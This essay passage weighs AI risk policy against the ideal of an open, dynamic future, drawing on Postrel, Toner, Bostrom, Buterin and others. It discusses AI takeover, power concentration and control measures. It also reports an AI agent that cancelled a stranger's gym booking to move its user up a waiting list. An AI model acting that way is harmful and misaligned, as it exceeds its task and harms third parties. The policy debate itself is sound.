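An AI system that does exactly what its owners want could also end an open future if they want to rule. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a small group might control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and form a world government that reflected only the group's values. Progress on alignment would not prevent this, and might help the group, which would need an AI it could trust.

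Most would-be dictators have failed to last because they needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can work slowly, and a hungry enough population will eventually stop cooperating. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that even history's worst regimes relied on human participation, which gave people some influence and meant that regimes collapsed if they did not meet basic needs. A ruler whose army and civil service were AI systems would not face this limit.

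MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to train an AI that closely imitated his personality, and to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. In that case, his death would not have ended his rule. MacAskill also cites a long record of rulers trying to stamp out rival beliefs, including a crusade in thirteenth-century France that killed about 200,000 Cathars. Rulers have thus often wanted lock-in but lacked the means to achieve it. He adds that if AI greatly speeds up its own development, one country's small lead could soon become decisive.

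I find it hard to see how a dynamist could dismiss this route, since distrust of concentrated power is one of the main reasons to be a dynamist.

This argument also counts against some ways of preventing an AI takeover. Toner writes that if people avoid the worst misuse and misalignment "by massively concentrating power", they have not succeeded. A government that secretly built advanced AI while banning everyone else from building it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by concentrating power in its own hands, which also threatens an open future.

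### Gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control of the future without any coup or rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer. A less obvious part is that these institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful.

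If AI systems can do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, the connection breaks. A company that insists on human decision-makers loses business to one that does not. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that gain from the change can spend profits on influencing politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to protect their own position. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could stay rich for a long time through investments or government payments, even as their share of economic power shrank towards nothing. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

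*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with other people who work alongside AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but the assistants subtly pull their work away from human values, important economic and cultural work could start to drift while humans still appear to be doing it.

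This route fits the worked example badly because no single trial fails. Each company that replaces its staff with AI may get the lower costs and better service it hoped for. In Postrel's system, people learn from failure what to stop doing, but here every step succeeds in the market and the harm comes from the steps combined.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let a gradual decline happen. He objects that accounts of such a decline include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as people noticing what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. He also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI alone could cause a sudden break in social life, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

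The criticism is fair about the likely course of events. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly explain why resistance would be difficult. They do make a good point about its timing. Strikes work because employers need workers, and boycotts because companies need customers. If AI is going to remove those needs, people will have to use their leverage before that happens. Even then, it is unclear what they should demand, since Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

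### Whether a dynamic society needs people

An economy of competing AI systems might be extremely inventive. New firms would appear, bad ideas would fail and good ones would spread, all much faster than today. Judged only by variation, feedback and adaptation, it could be the most dynamic society in history.

Toner rejects this conclusion because she thinks dynamism requires human agency, a condition she believes Postrel took for granted. Postrel does not write about it directly, but Toner thinks it is clear from the book that Postrel would not celebrate a world in which wealthy corporations create and compete while most people cannot take part. By the same reasoning, a world where AI systems make the decisions and humans are dead or powerless would not count as dynamic, however busy its economy was.

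Without the condition, Toner says, a focus on dynamism leads naturally to the outlook of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. She calls the result "much easier to achieve, much less appealing", and borrows Bostrom's description of such a future, "a Disneyland with no children". Not everyone who wants faster progress would accept that future. Andreessen, for example, looks forward in his manifesto to a population of 50 billion, which suggests that he wants people to be around.

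A more careful case for dropping the condition starts from MacAskill's point that AI systems which disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation, though he does not himself welcome an AI takeover. Calling that outcome bad in the long term requires judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. This judgement is harder to defend on the grounds of values alone if, as Hanson argues, our own descendants will also be "unaligned" with us. And if AI systems turned out to have experiences and interests, their civilisation would not be the empty Disneyland that Bostrom describes.

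An accelerationist who drops the condition still has a reason to fear some takeovers. If one AI with a fixed goal ruled everything, nobody, human or otherwise, would be free to experiment. The disagreement is about a future in which many AI systems compete and people no longer matter. Postrel's definition of dynamism does not rule that future out, but nearly all her reasons for wanting dynamism are about what it lets people do, so Toner's addition seems faithful to the book.

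Dynamists who accept Toner's condition have to weigh competition against human agency. For example, a law might require humans to make certain decisions in banks or courts, even if AI systems would decide better. Such a law would restrict competition, which looks stasist, but it might also preserve the human agency that Toner thinks dynamism needs.

### The reply that the probabilities are guesses

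A dynamist can accept this reasoning and still object that nobody knows how large the risk is. Karnofsky reports that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability. As the table shows, a hundredfold difference in the assumed risk is enough to turn a very good limit into a harmful one.

Bostrom answers that people have to act on their best estimate, even when it is poor. Before the first atomic test, some people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding could not be sure at the time. This seems right as an account of how to make decisions, since anyone who lets a trial go ahead is also acting on an estimate, whether or not they write it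 down. But it does not follow that an alarming guess deserves as much weight as a careful calculation.

The sociologist Steve Fuller objected to Bostrom's starting point, writing in 2015 for IEET, a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement technology, that Bostrom "treats risk as a threat rather than as an opportunity". He also thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. If so, most catastrophes would leave survivors who could learn from them, and Bostrom's argument would apply less often. Fuller's point does not extend to lock-in, though, because the survivors of a successful takeover may have no way to use what they have learned.

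*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, raises the most direct doubts about lock-in. Hanson argues that an agent can live forever without keeping the same values. Cities, firms and nations can last a very long time, but their values often change a great deal. Software does not age as people do, yet it "consistently rots". He thinks that only a very sudden leap in one AI's abilities would let it take over the world, and he considers such a leap unlikely. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, though this would do little to help people living under it before then.

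The comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks, because they change largely as new people join them, while an AGI's owners could reload the original copy. But reloading would lock in a goal only if developers could give an AGI a stable one in the first place, which Hanson rightly treats as unproven.

Hanson's other objection is harder to answer. In his book, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He suggests, for example, international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself freeze the world's values, and that MacAskill does not consider this danger. The danger remains even though MacAskill's 2025 essay does discuss how temporary power can become permanent.

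The value of q is as much a guess as the risk of catastrophe, so a dynamist who dismisses estimates of AI risk as speculation cannot treat a permanent world government as the predictable result of regulation. Still, judging from the worked example, the design of the authority deserves at least as much attention as the technical standards it enforces. With the original numbers and a q of 20 per cent, the limit gives a 74 per cent chance of an open future. Making every remaining trial perfectly safe would raise that to 80 per cent, while halving q would raise it to 83 per cent.

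## The case for reducing AI risk without central control

Some people who take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously worry almost as much about the authority that governments might create to prevent it. They look for ways to make society safer without relying on one body to stay competent and honest forever. Toner puts this view in Postrel's terms.

Toner thinks most attacks on AI safety advocates are misplaced. She disputes the charge that they are hostile to technology, because the ones she knows are early adopters who admire the Industrial Revolution. She also disputes the charge that they are timid, because many have close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She bases this on her impressions as an insider, not on a survey. She thinks the critics' real objection is to control, and that this objection has some merit. She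 writes that AI safety is not "inherently stasist", but that some of the policies its advocates favour most are.

Proposals for central control include worldwide surveillance of the kind Bostrom discussed, nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI in as few hands as possible), and licensing. The 2023 paper that proposed licences for training frontier models presented them as one option among several, but Toner recalls that people worried about existential risk treated them as the standard recommendation for months. She helped run two workshops that August on how a licensing system might work, and the organisers concluded that it was not feasible, at least then.

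She also objects to asking people for their "theory of victory", meaning the end state they are working towards. Nearly all the theories she has heard involve a single project building AGI, and the question of what happens next is usually put off until later. These theories do sound like Frederick Taylor's "one best way", but having a goal is not stasist in itself. "Nobody can seize permanent power" is also an end state, and it leaves almost everything open, so her complaint is fair only against theories that specify much more than that.

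Toner declines to call AI safety as a whole stasist because its advocates are often trying to protect an open future, and more of them now see concentrated power as a threat to it. She gives some of the credit for this shift to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. She also lists safety measures that need no central permission, such as transparency, whistleblower protections and independent audits, and matches them to Postrel's rules. She admits she does not really have a solution.

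### The urn of inventions

The surveillance proposal comes from an argument that a dynamist needs to answer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

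His main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Fortunately, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government might have closed every physics department, but somebody would have worked out the reason and talked. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate all the glass.

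Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly breaking the law, nor can they reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade.

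He considers several remedies. Stopping technology would bring the permanent stagnation that he also fears. Changing people's motives would do little, because one remaining fanatic might be enough. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk from inventions like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves much stronger global governance and preventive policing. For policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

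Bostrom does not say that anyone should build this. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that if a bad ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way, which is very close to Postrel's fear. Toner accepts that Bostrom may not have meant the paper to be prescriptive, but she thinks its tone has spread through much of the AI safety community.

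When people ask for her alternative, she first concedes that if black balls are real, humanity is probably finished. She adds that safety advocates fixate on remedies for black balls and ignore the harm those remedies would do in a world without black balls. She also suspects that many inventions that look black are dark grey, and that their danger depends on the society that receives them.

To test this answer, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a fatal black ball lies ahead, and that surveillance would give humanity a 50 per cent chance of surviving it. Without surveillance, the chance of an open future is 90 per cent. With it, the chance is 95 per cent multiplied by the chance that surveillance does not become a permanent tyranny. Surveillance is therefore worth having only if the risk of tyranny is below about 5 per cent. That limit falls to about 1 per cent if surveillance would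 save humanity from a black ball only one time in ten, as Toner's pessimism suggests, or if it would still work half the time but the chance of a black ball is only 2 per cent. If the chance of a black ball is 50 per cent and surveillance would work half the time, the limit is about 33 per cent.

So Toner's reply is persuasive to people who think black balls are rare, but much less so to others. Her concession is the weakest part, because she does not show that surveillance would fail, and people who expected to die without it would have good reason to try it. Her point about dark-grey balls is stronger. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, reaches a similar view by a different argument in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). He fears what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage.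 The harm a recipe does depends partly on the surroundings, since a pathogen that devastates one population may do nothing to an immune one. But he also thinks there may be recipes that no defence can stop, and that the only protection against those may be never to discover them.

Nielsen also asks whether surveillance could be much narrower than Bostrom's. One example is the screening of DNA made to order. Members of one industry consortium do about 80 per cent of this work, and they voluntarily screen customers and check the sequences ordered against a list of regulated pathogens. Researchers have proposed encrypting the process so that a screening service could check an order without learning its contents. After an outbreak, an outside authority could open a sealed record of the order with something like a search warrant. The present system has gaps, because some suppliers are outside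 the consortium and a determined customer can evade the screening quite easily. The list of pathogens could also help an attacker. But screening covers only one kind of dangerous purchase rather than everybody's whole life, so a dynamist could accept it much more readily than a freedom tag.

### The safety that markets supply

If a society can survive dark-grey inventions by preparing for them, someone has to prepare. Nielsen thinks markets are very good at supplying some kinds of safety. For example, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, had three crashes in its first year. Its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer jets. Passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly, so the companies had a strong reason to fix it.

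Markets tend to undersupply safety when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across people who were not part of the sale. Early refrigerators, for example, used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs, which solved the problem their customers could see but damaged the ozone layer. The damage took decades to understand, and governments had to agree a treaty to stop it.

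AI has both kinds of problem. Companies work hard to make their models follow instructions and avoid offending customers. Nielsen points out that this work also makes the models more attractive, which speeds up the development of more dangerous ones. But customers don't pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. Nielsen would like to tax the danger, but doubts that anyone could price it. The American government put the social cost of a tonne of carbon emissions at less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden, and carbon is far easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

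### Building the defences first

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes deliberately speeding up protective technology. He calls the approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or defensive accelerationism. Its supporters would favour inventions that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, and that work without a trusted authority in charge. Buterin thinks the two aims belong together because communities can look after themselves when defence is easy, whereas easy attack leaves people to fight until the strongest rules or to accept a permanent protector. On this view, good defences protect an open society partly by reducing the demand for somebody to control it.

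Buterin's example is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring caught the previous two outbreaks early, but this one spreads. People download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect the virus, and within weeks any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people rely on filtered indoor air, and about 60 per cent follow simple advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. As a result, each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies out without a lockdown. Air filters would work equally well against a virus that came from an animal or one that a terrorist made using an AI model.

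The plan fails if an attack comes before the filters are in place. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his original 2023 essay was that half a century might be enough time to build these defences, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. Bostrom raises a more permanent problem: building defences early does not help if attack still has the advantage once the technologies for attack and defence are both fully developed.

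Somebody must also pay for the defences. Nielsen noticed that Buterin's first essay rejected profit as a sufficient guide without saying how to change the market. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that a culture of building only defensive tools may not last once people have incentives to build other things. Buterin's 2025 essay suggests new ways to fund projects that benefit everyone. In one, human jurors compare a small sample of projects, and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to the rest. This might spread money more fairly, but it leaves open where enough money would come from.

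Buterin suggests two stopgaps in case there is little time. The first is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to improve their security. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would also want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. Each permit would apply to every chip or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

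Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI by refusing to sign, which is surprising in a plan for decentralisation. The all-or-nothing design prevents favouritism, but a body could still use the threat of refusal as blackmail. Still, the signatories could not decide what anyone did with a working chip, so they would have much less power than a licensing office that judges each project.

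### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner notes that the best model at any moment is extremely expensive to build, but that once somebody has reached a given level of ability, matching it soon becomes much cheaper. Rules aimed at the frontier can therefore apply to just a handful of companies, but a rule meant to keep a particular ability from spreading, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world where nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed an indefinite nonproliferation policy against terrorist misuse. She thinks it would be both invasive and ineffective.

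Toner's alternative is to treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm from a given spread of AI as well as trying to limit the spread. Toner's clearest example is biology, where OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, so in her view that buffer had already begun. She suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad antiviral drugs, though she says she is no expert. Companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases and by testing models to give earlier warning.

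This approach depends on how long the buffer is. Toner wrote that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since a publicly available model may still need expensive hardware. But an attacker can rent hardware, so the shorter figure is probably safer to plan with. A few months is enough time to fix a web browser, but not to build a vaccine factory or replace the computers in a country's hospitals. Toner admits that her approach may fail if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models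 that are already public much more dangerous.

Some readers who replied to Toner wanted more caution. One saw no need for people to adapt as fast as technology can move, and asked why countries should not slow AI down if they could agree to do so. The same reader thought mass surveillance might eventually become necessary and would be better designed calmly than in an emergency. Another worried that a society that had let dangerous AI spread might never be able to go back. This is a good objection to an open release, because nobody can undo one, whereas a developer can always end a delay.

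Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to invest in resilience, the ability of a system to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best example is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with odd inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this. Anyone can download one without a licence, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems and put money into using the tools. The change did cause some harm, and for a while teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline.

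The defenders who did well were mostly people with security teams. In August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier's blog featured a man who had asked an AI agent whether it could move him up a gym waiting list (Schneier, 2026). The agent discovered that the booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations, and it tested this by removing the person in first place. A gym is unlikely to run fuzzers, which test software automatically for bugs. As *The Dual-Use Gap* puts it, "Offense scales across weak targets", while each defence has to work in its own messy setting. Resilience therefore fails first at the schools, hospitals and small government offices that Kapoor and Narayanan themselves describe as under-defended.

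They also explain why governments have neglected those places. Resilience requires legislators to find money and many agencies to cooperate, which the American federal government does badly. An order to a few AI companies needs only the president. This is an argument for better government, but better government may not arrive in time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can let anyone publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that the law should strengthen hospitals instead of restricting models, but this works only if the hospitals are ready when the models come out. Toner supports open models in general but wants some delay before developers release the most advanced ones.

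### Preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should impose few restrictions now but give officials the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. Building that ability takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will probably act late and clumsily. They think even a small chance of improving a change as large as the Industrial Revolution justifies spending almost any amount of money on this preparation.

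They favor a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successors dropped. By their account, it would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also want rules that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. For similar reasons, they oppose Thierer's idea of overriding state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them.

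One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, citing the American government's use of such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. Yet they also say that the classic AI disasters would demand fast executive action "above all else". If an attack came in days, a well-informed agency might understand exactly what was happening but have no legal way to stop it. Their plan would fail in that case, though protection against abuse may be worth that risk.

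Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would rely more on private bodies. He told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence within 20 years is at least 80 per cent likely, but that he doubts an AI would turn against humanity. He is more worried that early regulation would lock society into a bad path. For example, open-source AI might later help balance the power of the AI companies, and a rule that suppressed it now could be hard to undo. Toner's reader feared instead that the spread of AI would be irreversible.

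Under Ball's plan, as Winter and Bullock describe it, private organisations would set safety standards for AI developers and check that the developers met them. A government office would approve these organisations and could remove unfit ones. Bills in several American states would create "independent verification organizations" along these lines. Competing standard-setters could try different methods, which should appeal to a dynamist. But their customers would be the AI companies, and most of the people at risk would have no part in the transaction, so this market has the weakness Nielsen describes. A company might choose the most lenient checker, and the government might discover the leniency only after a disaster. A purely private group also cannot force a reckless company to join.

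Ball does not think lawsuits are enough. If a terrorist causes a pandemic, he says, it is no comfort that the terrorist is liable, and AI companies still have a duty to guard against well-known dangers. This is a reason to use layered defences, where one layer can stop an attack that gets past another. Nielsen makes the same case for biology, where monitoring for new pathogens could catch what DNA screening misses. If three independent layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks, only one in 1,000 succeeds. At 100 attempts a year, that is about one success a decade. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000 a year, about ten succeed each year, even if the layers work as well as before. They might not, because the same AI system could help an attacker get past every layer.

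### When the attacker is an AI system

Most of these defences are meant for human attackers, and it is less clear that they would work against a misaligned AI. Buterin has argued that even a superintelligence would find it hard to wipe out a well-defended humanity with engineered diseases, hacking or persuasion. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* replies that such a system would probably find a better method than any that people can think of. If so, blocking each known method would not show that humanity is safe. But this argument depends on the system already being far ahead of everything defending against it. If AI abilities grow more gradually, defenders will have AI systems that are nearly as capable.

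But they would need to be able to trust those systems, and the companies that build them are also creating the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged this problem in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in September. He wrote that the world will need powerful, aligned AI for defence, but "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness".

Toner says her argument for adaptation does not cover AI takeover. People have long dealt with dangerous tools in bad hands but never with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that they could adapt. To prevent takeover, she is open to measures she thinks would be hopeless against terrorists. Export controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to train a frontier model. She also sees promise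 in building features into chips that would let the United States and China each check whether the other was keeping an agreement on advanced AI.

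## Whether planners and traditionalists share one outlook

Supporters of export controls and chip inspections assume that AI development will continue and that someone competent should direct it. Some critics of AI would object to parts of it however well it was managed. They dislike the idea of a machine writing sermons or keeping lonely people company, even if it were certified safe. In Postrel's scheme, the first group are technocrats, the second are reactionaries, and both are stasists. If she is right to group them together, an argument that answers one should largely answer the other.

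### What traditionalists want to protect

In 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Most people found the idea of cloning a human being repulsive, but many could not say why. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), Leon Kass, a doctor and biochemist who taught at the University of Chicago, argued that they should take the feeling seriously anyway. He conceded that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them. But he said that nobody can fully justify the horror of incest either, and that most people would distrust someone who thought the only objection to it was the genetic risk of inbreeding. Kass concluded that disgust sometimes expresses a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words, so anyone who wants to dismiss such a widespread revulsion should have to make the case.

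Kass does not explain how to tell a wise revulsion from a foolish one, a serious gap given that many people once felt the same disgust at interracial marriage. But his reasons for opposing cloning are surprising for a supposed enemy of the open future. He argues that parents who clone a basketball star give their child a genotype "that has already lived" and will expect the same life from it, whereas ordinary children take "an uncharted course into the future". Thirty years earlier, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had suggested that cloning could overcome the unpredictable variety of human reproduction. Kass was defending that unpredictability against Lederberg's wish to control the future.

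Kass's remedy was much less open-ended. He wanted a permanent law against cloning people, worldwide if possible.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank better known for defending free markets, took up his approach in February 2026, when it announced a Council on AI Ethics with nineteen members. In the council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd treats the gut reactions of ordinary citizens as a starting point for ethics, though he admits that they "may provoke more than they prove". In one of his examples, a churchgoer asks the pastor why a learned and well-built sermon fell flat, and finds out that an AI system wrote it during a busy week. No one has suffered an injury that a safety test could detect, but Boyd worries that a pastor who stops preparing sermons may slowly get worse at his vocation, because the preparation shapes the speaker as well as the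 audience.

Boyd does not ask for a ban, and he says the council does not presuppose how society as a whole should respond to AI. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *AI Ethics Council* page, the council aims to widen a debate that has settled into a choice between rapid development and precaution. It is hard to call this stasist in Postrel's sense, because the council has so far not asked the government to stop anyone from doing anything.

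Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he signed in May 2026. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. In the biblical story, all of humanity speaks one language and works on one tower until God scatters the builders, so the comparison suits a critic of central planning at least as well as an opponent of change.

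### What planners want to control

The case for expert regulation, like Hayek's case against planning, starts from what people don't know. A customer can tell whether a doughnut is stale, but not whether a pill will one day damage her liver, and her doctor may not know either. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 200 people has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing a death, and might easily blame it on something else. Somebody would have to follow about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one death. Market prices cannot convey this knowledge because no buyer has it yet. Somebody has to collect the cases deliberately, and the company that sells the drug has little reason to hurry.

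Insurers and hospitals can pool their records without a regulator, as a dynamist could reply, but they will usually find the problem only after many people have taken the drug. The planner wants the maker to look for it before then.

David Kessler, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the early 1990s, defended this principle after restricting silicone breast implants in 1992. Postrel quotes him as writing that the agency did not have to show that a device was unsafe, because the law "requires a positive demonstration of safety". He added that if people could make their own decisions about all the products the FDA regulates, "the whole rationale for the agency would cease to exist". The second argument is poor because it assumes that the agency ought to exist. The first is stronger, because if a product may stay on sale until somebody proves it harmful, its maker benefits from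 not finding out whether it is.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a more ambitious case for planning in 1967. He argued that advanced technology ties up specialists and capital for years, and that markets work badly when so much depends on reliability. Postrel thought Bill Gates and his generation of entrepreneurs had refuted him.

James Scott, a Yale political scientist who spent much of his career criticising planners, gives a humbler example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have a Durham Road too. These names work for locals, but if a driver is bleeding after a crash, an ambulance dispatcher from elsewhere needs to know which Durham Road he means. State officials had to override local habit to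 name the road Route 77, but that name could save the driver's life.

AI gives planners new examples of hazards that individuals cannot judge. The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, notes that private owners hold between 50 and 85 per cent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, and that many run old software that nobody can patch any more. A small water company cannot work out what the next AI model will enable an attacker to do to it. Such concerns led Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, to say on Fox News that AI models might need a review process like the FDA's. Hassett is not hostile to markets, which suggests that a person can hold the planner's view of one hazard without wanting to plan anything else.

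### Why Postrel joined them

Postrel's first reason for grouping planners with traditionalists is that both fear outcomes nobody chose. She opens her first chapter with a 1995 debate on the television show *Crossfire*, whose producers had put Jeremy Rifkin on the left and Pat Buchanan on the right. Rifkin said the high-tech economy destroyed jobs, and Buchanan told him he sounded like a Buchanan column. She thinks technocrats have the same fear but express it differently. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., for example, complained that the computer was creating "a world economy without a world polity". He wanted someone to be in charge, though he had no wish to return to village life.

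She also points to alliances between planners and traditionalists. The businessman Ross Perot, whom she calls the purest technocrat in recent American politics, thought good experts could simply solve the country's problems. When his supporters decided that corrupt politicians had spoiled the plan, many turned to reactionary causes. At a convention in 1995 they cheered Buchanan's nationalism, and their California chapter led grassroots campaigns against immigration.

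Her third ground is that reactionaries borrow the technocrats' tools. Her detailed example is the restriction of breast implants, in which the FDA enforced a moral opinion without having to state it. By her account, there was no scientific evidence that the implants caused serious disease. Feminist and antitechnology activists who disapproved of the implants campaigned against them on safety grounds, and the FDA then limited them almost entirely to women who had lost a breast to surgery. Kessler said that the decision involved no judgement about values, but the agency had counted a benefit for those patients and practically none for anyone else. Marcia Angell, the executive editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described the resulting standard: "since there were no benefits, there should be no risks".

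Kass's career fits this pattern too. In 1998 he complained that ethics commissions "grind down large questions of morals into small questions of procedure". A few years later he led one, President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics. In testimony to Congress that included his *Preventing a Brave New World*, he supported a bill against human cloning partly because it would give the country "some control" over biotechnology for the first time, and control is the value Postrel assigns to technocrats.

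But sharing a tool is weak evidence of sharing an outlook. Dynamists use Congress too, as Thierer does when he asks it to override state AI laws. Kass wanted control in order to stop what he saw as a much larger attempt at control. In First Things' *An Interview with Leon Kass*, he describes the technological disposition as a belief that people can rationally master every part of life "through technique". That description also fits Frederick Taylor's ideas.

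### Hayek's triangle

Hayek, Postrel's favourite philosopher, had faced the same problem of classification. In *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, he rejected the usual picture of a line with socialists at one end, conservatives at the other and liberals between them. By liberals he meant believers in limited government and free markets. He proposed a triangle instead, with each party in its own corner. Conservatives had drifted towards the socialist corner, he argued, because socialists had been pulling harder.

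Much of the essay nevertheless supports Postrel. Hayek thought conservatives felt safe only when "some higher wisdom watches and supervises change". He said that they, like socialists, cared more about who held power than about how far it extended, and felt entitled to force their values on other people. He wanted a name for "the party of life, the party that favors free growth and spontaneous evolution", but found no new one he liked and settled for calling himself an "Old Whig". Postrel probably had this passage in mind when she called dynamists "the party of life".

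Hayek departs from Postrel's scheme in his treatment of knowledge. He credited conservative thinkers, including some whose politics he considered reactionary, with understanding how language, law and morals develop without a designer. He placed liberals between the socialist, who wants to rebuild every institution according to his own reason, and the conservative, who turns to mysticism where reason fails. Liberals share the conservative's doubt that anyone has all the answers, but they would let institutions keep developing freely, while conservatives usually admire such development only in the past.

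Postrel's framework rests on a theory of knowledge, which makes it awkward for her to group technocrats with traditionalists. If the basic error is to think that a few clever people can redesign a society, technocrats commit it and traditionalists mostly do not. The two groups do agree that the government may stop other people from changing things. Kass, for example, sides with the planners when he asks for a law, though he shares Hayek's view that people know more than they can explain.

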